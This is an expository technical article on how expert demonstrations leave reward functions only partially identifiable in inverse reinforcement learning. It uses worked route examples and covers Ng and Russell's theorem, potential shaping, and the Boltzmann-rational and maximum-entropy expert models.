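# Ambiguity of Demonstrations in Imitation Learning: What an Expert's Choices Cannot Reveal About the Reward

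## Why an expert's best choices do not reveal all its preferences

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of an *expert* who already acts well. The expert is usually a person but sometimes another program. A *demonstration* is one recorded choice or sequence of choices. Many researchers want to copy the expert's behavior and also learn its preferences, because preferences carry over to situations that nobody has recorded.

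An expert who always takes the best option shows an observer which option is best, but not how the expert ranks the others or how much it prefers one to another. Many different preferences therefore fit the same demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not reduce their number. This ambiguity of demonstrations matters little to a learner that will only face the expert's own situation, but it can matter a great deal to one that will face others.

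### Rewards, policies and ways of learning them

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or step a number. Chess has an easy one, which Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use as their example: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, usually with a discount on the later ones:

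$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action if the policy is random. A chess player's policy, for example, would fix a move for every position. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions available in each, and the rules by which actions change the state. In chess, that means the board, the pieces and the legal moves, but not the scoring. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process.

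Once there is a reward function, a program can compute a good policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the earliest methods, which lets the program act, adds up the return of each run, and makes the actions that led to high returns more probable.

Few tasks come with a score. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) mentions a robot arm that should grasp an object safely and a language model that should always speak politely. It is extremely hard to write a reward for such tasks that a program could not maximise in some unwanted way. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver trades off several things and could hardly write down exactly how much each matters relative to the others, but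 can still drive.

Imitation learning starts from the recorded drive. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives gripping a wet cup as an example of something a person can show more easily than specify. Behaviour cloning uses no reward function. As Rawat and Rust point out, it also does not assume that the expert's actions were good.

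*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that an expert acts to maximise some reward function, and looks for one that could explain the expert's behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is for Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, which describes how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

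Learning from *comparisons* uses the expert's judgments instead of demonstrations. The expert looks at two routes, or two recordings of a robot at work, and says which is better.

### Three options, one choice

An example with three options is enough to show the whole difficulty. Let A, B and C be three routes to work, where A is the one over the bridge. The environment has a single state, the front door, and the trip ends after one choice, so the return is just the reward of the route. Compare two reward functions:

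| | A | B | C | Best route | Best route with A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A | B |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | A | C |

An expert is *optimal* if it always takes an option of highest value. An optimal expert takes A every morning under either reward, so a record of a hundred mornings on A has probability 1 under both. By Bayes' rule, this record does not change the odds between the two rewards, and neither would a record of ten thousand mornings.

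Suppose the bridge now closes. If reward 1 is the true one but the learner has settled on reward 2, the learner takes C and gets 0, whereas B would have given 0.9. The opposite mistake loses the same amount of reward.

Behaviour cloning does not help to rank B and C. On this record, it ends up with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C. If A is removed, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 means dividing zero by zero. In practice, a neural network would leave some tiny probability on B and on C, but the ratio between them would be an accident of training, unsupported by the demonstrations.

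The record does exclude every reward that puts B or C above A. Suppose a learner starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each route. The mornings on A then remove two thirds of the possibilities. In the remaining third, B beats C exactly as often as C beats B. A loss of 0.9 is also close to the worst possible on this scale. Averaged over the remaining rewards, tossing a coin between B and C gives a loss of 0.125. The expected loss therefore depends a good deal on which rewards one finds plausible to begin with, and the demonstrations do not settle that.

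Even knowing how the expert ranks the routes would not always be enough to choose between them. Suppose the expert ranks them A, B, C, and the bridge on route A is now open on a random half of the days. A commuter who heads for the bridge and finds it closed has to take C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, trying the bridge is worth 0.5 on average. The commuter should therefore take B if it is worth 0.9, but try the bridge if B is worth only 0.1. The ranking and the old demonstrations are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which choice is better, and the wrong one loses 0.4 on average.

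Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general principle that if two reward functions induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*, and the rewards that fit the data form the *feasible set*. They add that this ambiguity does no harm when every reward in the set leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, while the bridge stays open, the learner crosses it under both reward 1 and reward 2.

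### Ties are a different matter

A different problem arises when several options tie for best. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 0), so routes A and B are equally good, but the expert takes A every day out of habit. The learner doesn't find out that B is just as good. The expert could have shown this without making a mistake, by taking B on some mornings.

Under reward 1 or reward 2, the expert has no such opportunity, because B and C are both worse than A and an optimal expert never chooses either. Asking it to vary its behaviour as much as optimality allows would not help, since only A is optimal. To rank B and C, an observer must see the expert make a mistake, see it act in a changed environment, or ask it a question.

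The two situations can also produce the same record. A hundred mornings on A fit rewards of (1, 1, 0) as well as they fit (1, 0.9, 0), so a learner cannot tell whether B is as good as A, slightly worse, or terrible. It is therefore useful to distinguish these two sources of ambiguity, because more varied experts will help with ties but not with the ranking of options that no optimal expert takes.

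Demonstrations that do contain several good options create another problem. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages their steering drives into it. *Physical AI* treats this averaging as a separate error with its own remedies. It concerns how to fit a policy to choices in the data, whereas the ranking of B and C is missing from the data.

### Where the problem comes from

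Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to determine the reward function an agent is maximising from measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and, if available, a model of the physical environment. He had living creatures in mind as well as machines. The reward functions of people and animals cannot be observed directly, so a modeller has to infer them from behaviour.

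Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), gave the first methods and encountered the ambiguity. They called it *degeneracy*, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. The most extreme of these is a constant reward. If all three routes have the value 1, every way of getting to work is optimal, including always taking A. Because a constant reward ranks all behaviours equally, it fits any behaviour in any environment.

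Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. For the three routes, with values between 0 and 1, this rule selects (1, 0, 0). That eliminates the constant reward, but it also makes B and C equal, which no evidence supports. When the bridge closes, a learner with this reward can only toss a coin between B and C, and it loses 0.45 on average whether reward 1 or reward 2 is true. Selection rules like this one give the learner a definite answer but no further information about the expert.

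Economists encountered this problem earlier in dynamic discrete choice, which also estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust list proofs by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and by Rust in 1994 that behaviour alone does not determine the underlying rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still faces the problem, even though it considers several imperfect demonstrators instead of one perfect one. A constant reward still fits the demonstrations, but it cannot separate the demonstrators from worse behaviour. The method gets around this by using a baseline policy that the user knows or assumes to be much worse, which adds information that the demonstrations lack.

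Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates three causes: the constant reward, changes of scale, and rewards that really differ but make the same behaviour optimal. Measuring reward in cents instead of dollars does not change which behaviour is optimal, and neither does adding the same amount to every state. If reward 1 is multiplied by 100 and 5 is added to each route, the learner still takes B when the bridge closes. A learner can rule out the constant reward, but it will then be wrong about an expert who is truly indifferent. Rewards 1 and 2 are of the third kind, since no change of units turns one into the other.

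### Why anyone wants the reward

This ambiguity matters mainly if a copy of the expert's behaviour does not do everything people want, and Ng and Russell thought it did not. In a passage that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes, they describe the reward function as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

Researchers most often give transfer as the reason to learn a reward function rather than only a policy. A policy records what to do in the situations demonstrated, and *Physical AI* notes that even a very accurate copy can fail when it runs by itself and reaches states the demonstrations did not cover. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

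Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged robot called the ant learned to walk by two methods. In the first, the learner adjusts its policy until a second program can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The second method sets up a similar contest but extracts a reward function from it. When the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs, the copied gait failed completely, but the learner could use the extracted reward to develop a crawl. The proof behind the second method holds only when the reward depends on the state alone and actions have no random effects, so the experiment is evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a changed body but does not guarantee that it will.

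A reward also lets a learner do better than its teacher. A program that copies a grandmaster's moves is unlikely to become much stronger than the grandmaster. A program that has the chess reward can keep improving by playing against itself, and programs have reached superhuman strength this way. Nobody can outdo an optimal expert in the expert's own environment, so this advantage applies when the expert makes mistakes or when the learner can do something the expert can't, such as drive a faster car for which a different route is best.

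Some people want to know the preferences themselves. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give preference elicitation as an example where the goal is to learn the reward. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who studies what motivates a mouse and a marketer who wants to know what visitors to a website value. Economists use estimated preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax varied so little over time that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what consumers wanted from cars and simulated alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

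In AI alignment research, the preferences at issue are the user's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, although the robot does not initially know what that reward is. A robot that has only seen the person take A may have to act when A is unavailable.

The ambiguity causes problems in most of the uses that justify searching for a reward. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that imply the same behaviour under one set of environment rules can imply different behaviour under another. Any reward in the feasible set will do while the bridge is open, but once it closes, the learner needs the true reward and may have the wrong one.

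### Three responses

Researchers have tried to reduce the ambiguity in three ways:

- Use the expert's mistakes, since someone who strays to B more often than to C probably prefers B.
- Observe the expert in other situations, for instance with the bridge closed, or observe other experts.
- Ask the expert to compare options, including B against C.

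## Which rewards fit an optimal expert

All three responses start from the set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell worked out this set exactly in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result assumes that the expert is optimal and that the reward of a step depends only on the state. The second assumption matters a good deal, but it makes the mathematics simple enough to do by hand.

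### Ng and Russell's theorem

Take an environment with n states and write the reward as a column R of n numbers, one for each state. For a policy π, let P_π be the table whose row for state s contains the probabilities of landing in each state after the policy's action in s. Let P_a be the same table for someone who takes action a everywhere. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is the discount. Then π is optimal for R exactly when

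$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every row, that is, for every state.

The derivation starts from the value V(s), the expected return of someone who starts in s and follows π. This value consists of the reward of s plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, which is the Bellman equation:

$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V.$$

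Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_π)V = R, so V = (I − γP_π)^(-1)R. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the inverse as the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Multiplying R by this sum adds the current reward to the discounted reward expected one step later, then two steps later, and so on.

Suppose the expert departs from its policy π once, by taking action a in state s, and then returns to π. Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this departure with following π throughout. Departing is worth R(s) + γ(P_aV)(s), and following π is worth R(s) + γ(P_πV)(s). R(s) and γ cancel, so departing brings no gain exactly when the entry for s in (P_π − P_a)V is at least 0. Replacing V by (I − γP_π)^(-1)R gives the theorem.

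Checking single departures from π is enough. If no single departure improves the return, then the last departure in a plan with several brings no gain over returning to π a step earlier. The expert can drop it without loss, then drop the one before, and so on until only π is left. Discounting extends the argument to plans that never stop departing, because what happens far in the future hardly affects the return.

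### Three places with free movement

Let A, B and C now be three places. From each of them, one action leads to A, one to B and one to C. The expert always goes to A and stays there, so every row of P_π is (1, 0, 0). At γ = 0.9,

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\9&1&0\\9&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Being in A is worth 10 R(A), because the expert collects R(A) forever. Being in B is worth R(B) + 9 R(A), because the expert collects R(B) once and moves to A at the next step. The advantage of moving to A rather than B is 10 R(A) − 9 R(A) − R(B), or R(A) − R(B). The theorem gives six inequalities here, two for each of three states, but they reduce to R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C), which don't depend on the discount.

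If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the candidate rewards fill a cube, and the ones that fit the expert form a pyramid inside it. The pyramid's tip is (0, 0, 0) and its base is the face where R(A) = 1, so it takes up one third of the cube's volume, the same share as with the three routes. With n places instead of three, the share is 1/n, since each place is equally likely to be the best.

This share makes demonstrations look more informative than they are. With ten places, they exclude 90 per cent of the candidates, but the other nine places can still come in any of 362,880 orders, all equally probable. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, measure ambiguity by a volume of this kind, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They also prove that an estimated reward can make the expert optimal and still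 rate two other policies as equal when one is much worse under the true reward. Ng and Russell's choice of (1, 0, 0) has this flaw if the true reward is (1, 0.9, 0).

Demonstrations can reveal more when moving takes time. Suppose the places lie in a row, C, B, A, the expert can move one place per step or stay, and γ is 0.5. The expert starts in C, walks through B to A and stays there. Under reward 2, where A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.9, staying in C would have returned 1.8 and the walk only 1.4, so the walk rules out reward 2. The theorem now requires R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(C) ≤ ½(R(A) + R(B)), which a quarter of the cube satisfies. C may still be better than B, as in (1, 0, 0.4), but only within that limit. A more patient expert reveals less about the reward because the step through B matters less to it. At γ = 0.9, staying and walking have equal returns under reward 2, so that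 reward fits again.

At the other extreme, suppose the expert can move freely but cycles from A to B to C forever. Each place must then be at least as rewarding as the other two, so only a constant reward fits. That reward would make the expert indifferent between the places, but a night watchman who walks this loop probably cares how long ago he last checked each door. A reward that depends only on place cannot express that.

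Komanduru and Honorio sort all such problems into three cases: only the zero reward fits the policy, other rewards fit but none makes the policy strictly better than every alternative, or some reward does make it strictly better. The first case cannot arise here, since a constant reward of 1 also fits any policy. The watchman belongs to the second case. For an expert who always goes to A, a learner can require the policy to be strictly better, which rules out the constant rewards. But constant rewards and ties lie on the surface of the pyramid and have no volume, so excluding them leaves the pyramid's volume unchanged, and Rewards 1 and 2 both remain.

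More data would not shrink the set of rewards that fit the expert. Komanduru and Honorio calculate how many observations a learner needs if it knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the effects of actions. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and is larger still if the policy is only slightly better than its alternatives. With enough observations, the learner finds a reward that really does make the expert optimal. The data also helps it locate the boundaries of the set more exactly.

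Some researchers therefore estimate the whole feasible set instead of a single reward, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli do in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in the theoretical literature, and replaces its yes-or-no test with degrees of fit, which makes efficient algorithms possible in much larger environments. Degrees of fit help with rewards that almost fit, but they can't distinguish Rewards 1 and 2, which both fit perfectly.

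### Differences of units and real differences

Many rewards in the pyramid differ only in scale and offset. Amin and Singh call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, their effects and the discount. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when you can get one from the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding the same constant in every state.

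By Ng and Russell's theorem, adding the same constant to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number keeps the expert's policy optimal. At γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every state's reward raises every value by 50, so P_πV and P_aV both rise by 50 and their difference stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales this difference but does not change its sign.

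To compare rewards without regard to units, Amin and Singh subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. The reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Apart from the constant reward, this reduces the pyramid to two edges of the cube, (1, x, 0) and (1, 0, x), with x anywhere from 0 to 1. Reward 1 lies near the end of one edge and reward 2 near the end of the other. Ng and Russell's choice of (1, 0, 0) is the corner where the edges meet. The edge determines which state is second best, and x is that state's rescaled reward.

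Amin and Singh therefore distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the units and the constant reward. *Experimental unidentifiability* covers rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in some other environment.

They conclude that a learner should be allowed to return any answer when the expert's reward is constant, but should find every other reward up to its units. An expert with a constant reward is indifferent and may behave like any other expert, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misjudge some experts who do have preferences.

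They call representational ambiguity superficial because it never changes what the agent would do. This seems right for one agent's own choices, but weighing one person's reward against another's requires common units, which behaviour does not supply. Even for one agent, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if it applies forever. If a task can end, with a reward of 0 from then on, an extra 5 for every step before the end gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

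Experimental ambiguity is not superficial in this sense, because different routes are optimal under rewards 1 and 2 once the bridge closes. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x on a grid. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y also carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever that does not lengthen the trip. Both explanations fit the same policy in every square, and only behaviour in a different environment could separate them.

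Amin and Singh also measured a learner's error when it has only one environment. In a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The learner was given the agent's whole policy in a single maze and chose a reward by Ng and Russell's rule. Over 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the rule, the best combination of maze and setting still had an average error above 5 on its worst square. They compared the raw numbers, so part of that error may only reflect a difference in scale. The error is still large for a learner that had the whole policy and the most favourable maze.

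### Potential shaping

If the reward may depend on the whole step, from state s by action a to state s′, many more rewards fit. The best-known way of producing them is *potential shaping*. Give each state any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward of every step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping changes the reward for each transition by adding the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

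To see it in numbers, go back to three places with free movement and γ = 0.9. Let each step pay what reward 1 assigns to the place it leads to, so 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Give B a potential of 10 and the other two a potential of 0. The step from A to B now pays 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, which looks like a strong reason to leave A. But the step from B back to A pays 1 − 10 = −9, and each further step spent in B pays 0.9 + 9 − 10 = −0.1. For an agent that starts in A, the returns come out as follows:

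| Course of events | Return before shaping | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 10 |
| Go to B, come back and stay in A | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Go to B and stay there | 9 | 9 |

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every return from B falls by exactly 10. For example, going from B to A and staying there was worth 10 and is now worth 0. Because all the options from B lose the same amount, their order and the differences between them do not change, so even an expert who makes mistakes does not reveal the potentials.

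Adding a harmless constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to every step. If rewards may depend only on the state, only uniform potentials work regardless of which states the actions lead to, which explains why Amin and Singh's list of equivalent rewards is so short.

Shaping is safe only if the discount stays the same. Suppose a learner infers the shaped reward above and plans with γ = 0.5. The round trip to B is then worth 5.9 and staying in A only 2, so the learner leaves A. Under the original reward and the same discount, it would stay, because the round trip is worth only 1.9.

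### The exact limits of an optimal policy

Potential shaping preserves how much worse each action is than the best one. An optimal expert does not reveal these amounts, so its behaviour must allow more than shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove exactly how much more for an expert that uses every optimal action with some probability. Its policy determines the reward up to *optimality-preserving transformations*. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that

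$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the state that follows, which may be random, and 𝔼 denotes the expected value.

The definition can be used to construct every reward that fits. We first choose any numbers Ψ, which become the values of the states. For each optimal action, we set the reward so that the two sides of the definition are equal. For every other action, we set the reward lower than the one that would make them equal, by any amount.

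Three places with free movement allow nine different steps, so a reward consists of nine numbers. Three come from Ψ, which can be chosen freely, and the other six are shortfalls, one for each step to B or C, which only have to be greater than zero. If Ψ = 0 everywhere, going to A has reward 0, while going to B might have reward −0.001 and going to C −1,000,000, or the other way round. An observer who knows the expert's policy exactly can tell which shortfalls are zero, but not how large the others are.

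Random transitions allow still more rewards to fit, because the condition depends only on the expected reward. If an action leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 2 for reaching B and 0 for reaching C fits exactly as well as a reward of 1 for reaching either. If the probability of reaching B later rose to 0.9, the first reward would average 1.8 and the second would still average 1. Skalse and Abate note that earlier analyses missed this source of ambiguity. It disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action at the start of the step.

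Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing the set of all optimal policies leaves exactly the same rewards possible. Any reward that fits such an expert is therefore enough to find every optimal policy in that environment.

### States the expert never visits

So far the observer has known what the expert would do in every state, but a recording shows only the states the expert reaches. Amin and Singh say that a reward fits such a recording if the unseen choices can be filled in so that the whole policy is optimal. For rewards on steps, Skalse and colleagues show in general that recordings of an expert that uses all its optimal actions determine which actions are optimal in the states it visits. In other states any actions could be optimal, so the reward there is almost unconstrained. The only restriction is that steps from visited to unvisited states must have rewards low enough to cancel any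 advantage of reaching the unvisited states.

Suppose the expert starts in A and never leaves. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total discounted value of 10. Let staying in B give 100 per step, for a value of 1,000, and let the step from A to B give −900. Discounted by one step, the value of B is 900, so moving there is worth 0 in total. That is less than 10, so the expert stays in A. Going through C is no better if the step from A to C also gives −900 and the step from C to B gives 0.

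People who never leave their home town may likewise think it is the best one, or they may only dread the move. A learner that starts in B and copies the supposed preference for A gets a return of 10 (if that step gives a reward of 1, as before) and gives up 1,000. The learner would have known not to move to A if the recordings had included the expert's choice in B.

This mistake is possible only if the reward can penalize the move itself. If the reward depends only on the place and moving carries no penalty, the expert will go to B whenever B is better than A. Which rewards fit a recording therefore depends partly on the kinds of reward the learner considers, and the recording cannot determine what those kinds should be.

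### When the expert hides a tie

The results of Skalse and colleagues apply to an expert that uses every optimal action, but an expert can be optimal without doing so. In any of these environments, some optimal policy uses only one action in each state, and an expert that has found it has no reason to vary its actions.

Under the tied reward from before, (1, 1, 0), an expert that uses all its optimal actions sometimes goes to A and sometimes to B. Its choices fit only rewards with R(A) = R(B) and R(C) below both, which form a flat sheet with no volume inside the cube. If the expert goes only to A out of habit, every reward in the pyramid fits. The pyramid fills a third of the cube, and R(B) can be anything from 0 to R(A).

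The constant reward also fits. It makes every action optimal, so an expert that used all its optimal actions would take every action. If a learner knew the expert behaved this way, a record containing only A would rule out the constant reward. Without that knowledge, an action the expert never takes may be worse than A or just as good. Ng and Russell's condition therefore uses "≥", because a strict inequality would exclude ties.

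## First view: the expert's mistakes reveal the reward

An expert who mistakenly chooses B more often than C probably prefers B to C. To quantify this preference, a learner has to assume how often people make mistakes of a given size.

### Two models of an expert who errs

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially in their value. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

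$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Researchers call this expert *noisily optimal* or *Boltzmann-rational*, and they call β its *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows its mistakes become rarer. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

For each of the three routes, Q* equals the route's reward. Under reward 1, which is (1, 0.9, 0), an expert with β = 5 takes A on 62 per cent of mornings, B on 37.6 per cent and C on 0.4 per cent.

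Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula in a different way. They used the principle of maximum entropy to get a probability distribution over the choices of real drivers, whose data are noisy and imperfect. The entropy of a policy in a given state is −Σ π ln π, which is 0 if the expert always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally probable. In their model, the probability of a whole course of events grows exponentially with its total reward.

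Ziebart's work of 2010 led to a version for environments with chance in them, the *maximum causal entropy* expert. This expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its own choices, with weight 1/β. It also chooses with exponential probabilities, but Q* gives way to a "soft" value:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S')+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q_{\text{soft}}(S',a'))\right].$$

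The logarithm of the sum, divided by β, is a smoothed maximum. It lies slightly above the value of the best action, and further above it if several actions are nearly as good.

The two models agree on a single choice but can differ when there are several steps. Suppose one door leads to a room with one exit, another leads to a room with two, and every exit gives a reward of 1. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses the doors equally often, because the best exit behind each is worth the same. A maximum-entropy expert with γ = 0.9 chooses the door to the room with two exits 1.87 times as often as the other, whatever β is. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, prefer the maximum-entropy model because it takes account of all the ways to do a task, not only the best one.

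### Reading values off the odds

In either model, the denominator is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\beta\,[\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\,].$$

Suppose a learner knows that β = 5 and has a record of a thousand mornings, with 620 on A, 376 on B and 4 on C. The logarithm of 620/376 is 0.50, and dividing by 5 gives 0.10, so A is worth 0.10 more than B. The logarithm of 620/4 is 5.04, so A is worth 1.01 more than C. These values match reward 1 almost exactly, apart from a constant, so the learner takes B when the bridge closes.

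The record also shows how large the differences are, so this learner can decide whether to try the bridge on days when it may be closed.

The model can even tell a tie from a preference, but only because it assumes that a noisy expert takes equally rewarding options equally often. If the reward were (1, 1, 0), the probability of the expert taking A on a hundred mornings in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰, so the learner concludes from such a record that B is worse. But an expert who takes A out of habit would leave the same record, and the model doesn't account for habit.

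The formula can be useful even when it is only approximately right. Ramachandran and Amir simulated experts in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some experts had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither kind was designed to follow the formula. Their method still came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and the policies it produced had lower loss. Ng and Russell's method was at a disadvantage with these experts because it assumes an optimal one.

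### What the odds leave open

The odds compare actions within one state, so they are unaffected by potential shaping, which shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known β, the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert determines the reward up to potential shaping and *redistribution over successor states*. Redistribution changes the rewards for the states an action may lead to but keeps the action's expected reward the same. The policy of a maximum causal entropy expert leaves the same ambiguity.

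Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out every reward that fits a maximum-entropy expert. They let the reward f depend on the state and the action only, so redistribution does not arise. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the expert's policy and v the values of the states:

$$f(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

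where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

Half of the proof rearranges the equation for the expert's policy, ln π = β(Q − V), where V is the soft value of the state and Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives the formula, with V in place of v.

The other half has to show that any v will do. Give the expert the reward f and let g(s) be β times the difference between the state's actual value and v(s). The equation for the values then reduces to

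$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

Where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all at least exp(γg), so g ≥ γg there. Since γ is below 1, this minimum cannot be negative. By the same argument, the maximum cannot be positive. Hence g is 0 everywhere, and the values are v.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and n remain free. For three places with free movement, six of the nine numbers are known, namely the shortfalls of going to B or C instead of A from each place. A noisy expert reveals each shortfall exactly, while an optimal expert shows only that it is greater than zero.

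The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward equal to (1/β) ln π. Every state then has the same value, so the expert has no reason to plan ahead. A careful planner and an expert who considers only immediate reward can therefore behave identically. Cao and colleagues add that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This claim seems too strong for deterministic tasks. If every path through the two doors is equally likely, the expert takes the door that leads to two exits twice as often as the other, although neither door gives any reward by itself.

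Recordings of a noisy expert reveal almost as much about the reward as its full policy does. Skalse and colleagues show that the recordings leave only one more thing undetermined, the rewards for steps nobody can reach. In the earlier example, the expert stays in A for a reward of 1 per step, although B gives 100 per step, because moving carries a penalty of 900. Moving is worth 10 less than staying, so with β = 0.5 this expert moves to B by mistake about once in 149 steps, and then stays there. From this, a learner can infer that being in B is better than being in A.

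### The same model in economics

Economists call their version *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that it is the same model as the maximum-entropy expert.

In the economists' version, the commuter makes no mistakes. Each morning, every route has a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see, such as a passenger to drop off near B, and the commuter takes the route with the highest total value. If these bonuses and penalties are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exponential in value, as before.

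Kang points out that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. But how a machine should help depends on which one is true. It should steer the commuter back to the bridge if the trip to B was a mistake, but not if there was a passenger to drop off.

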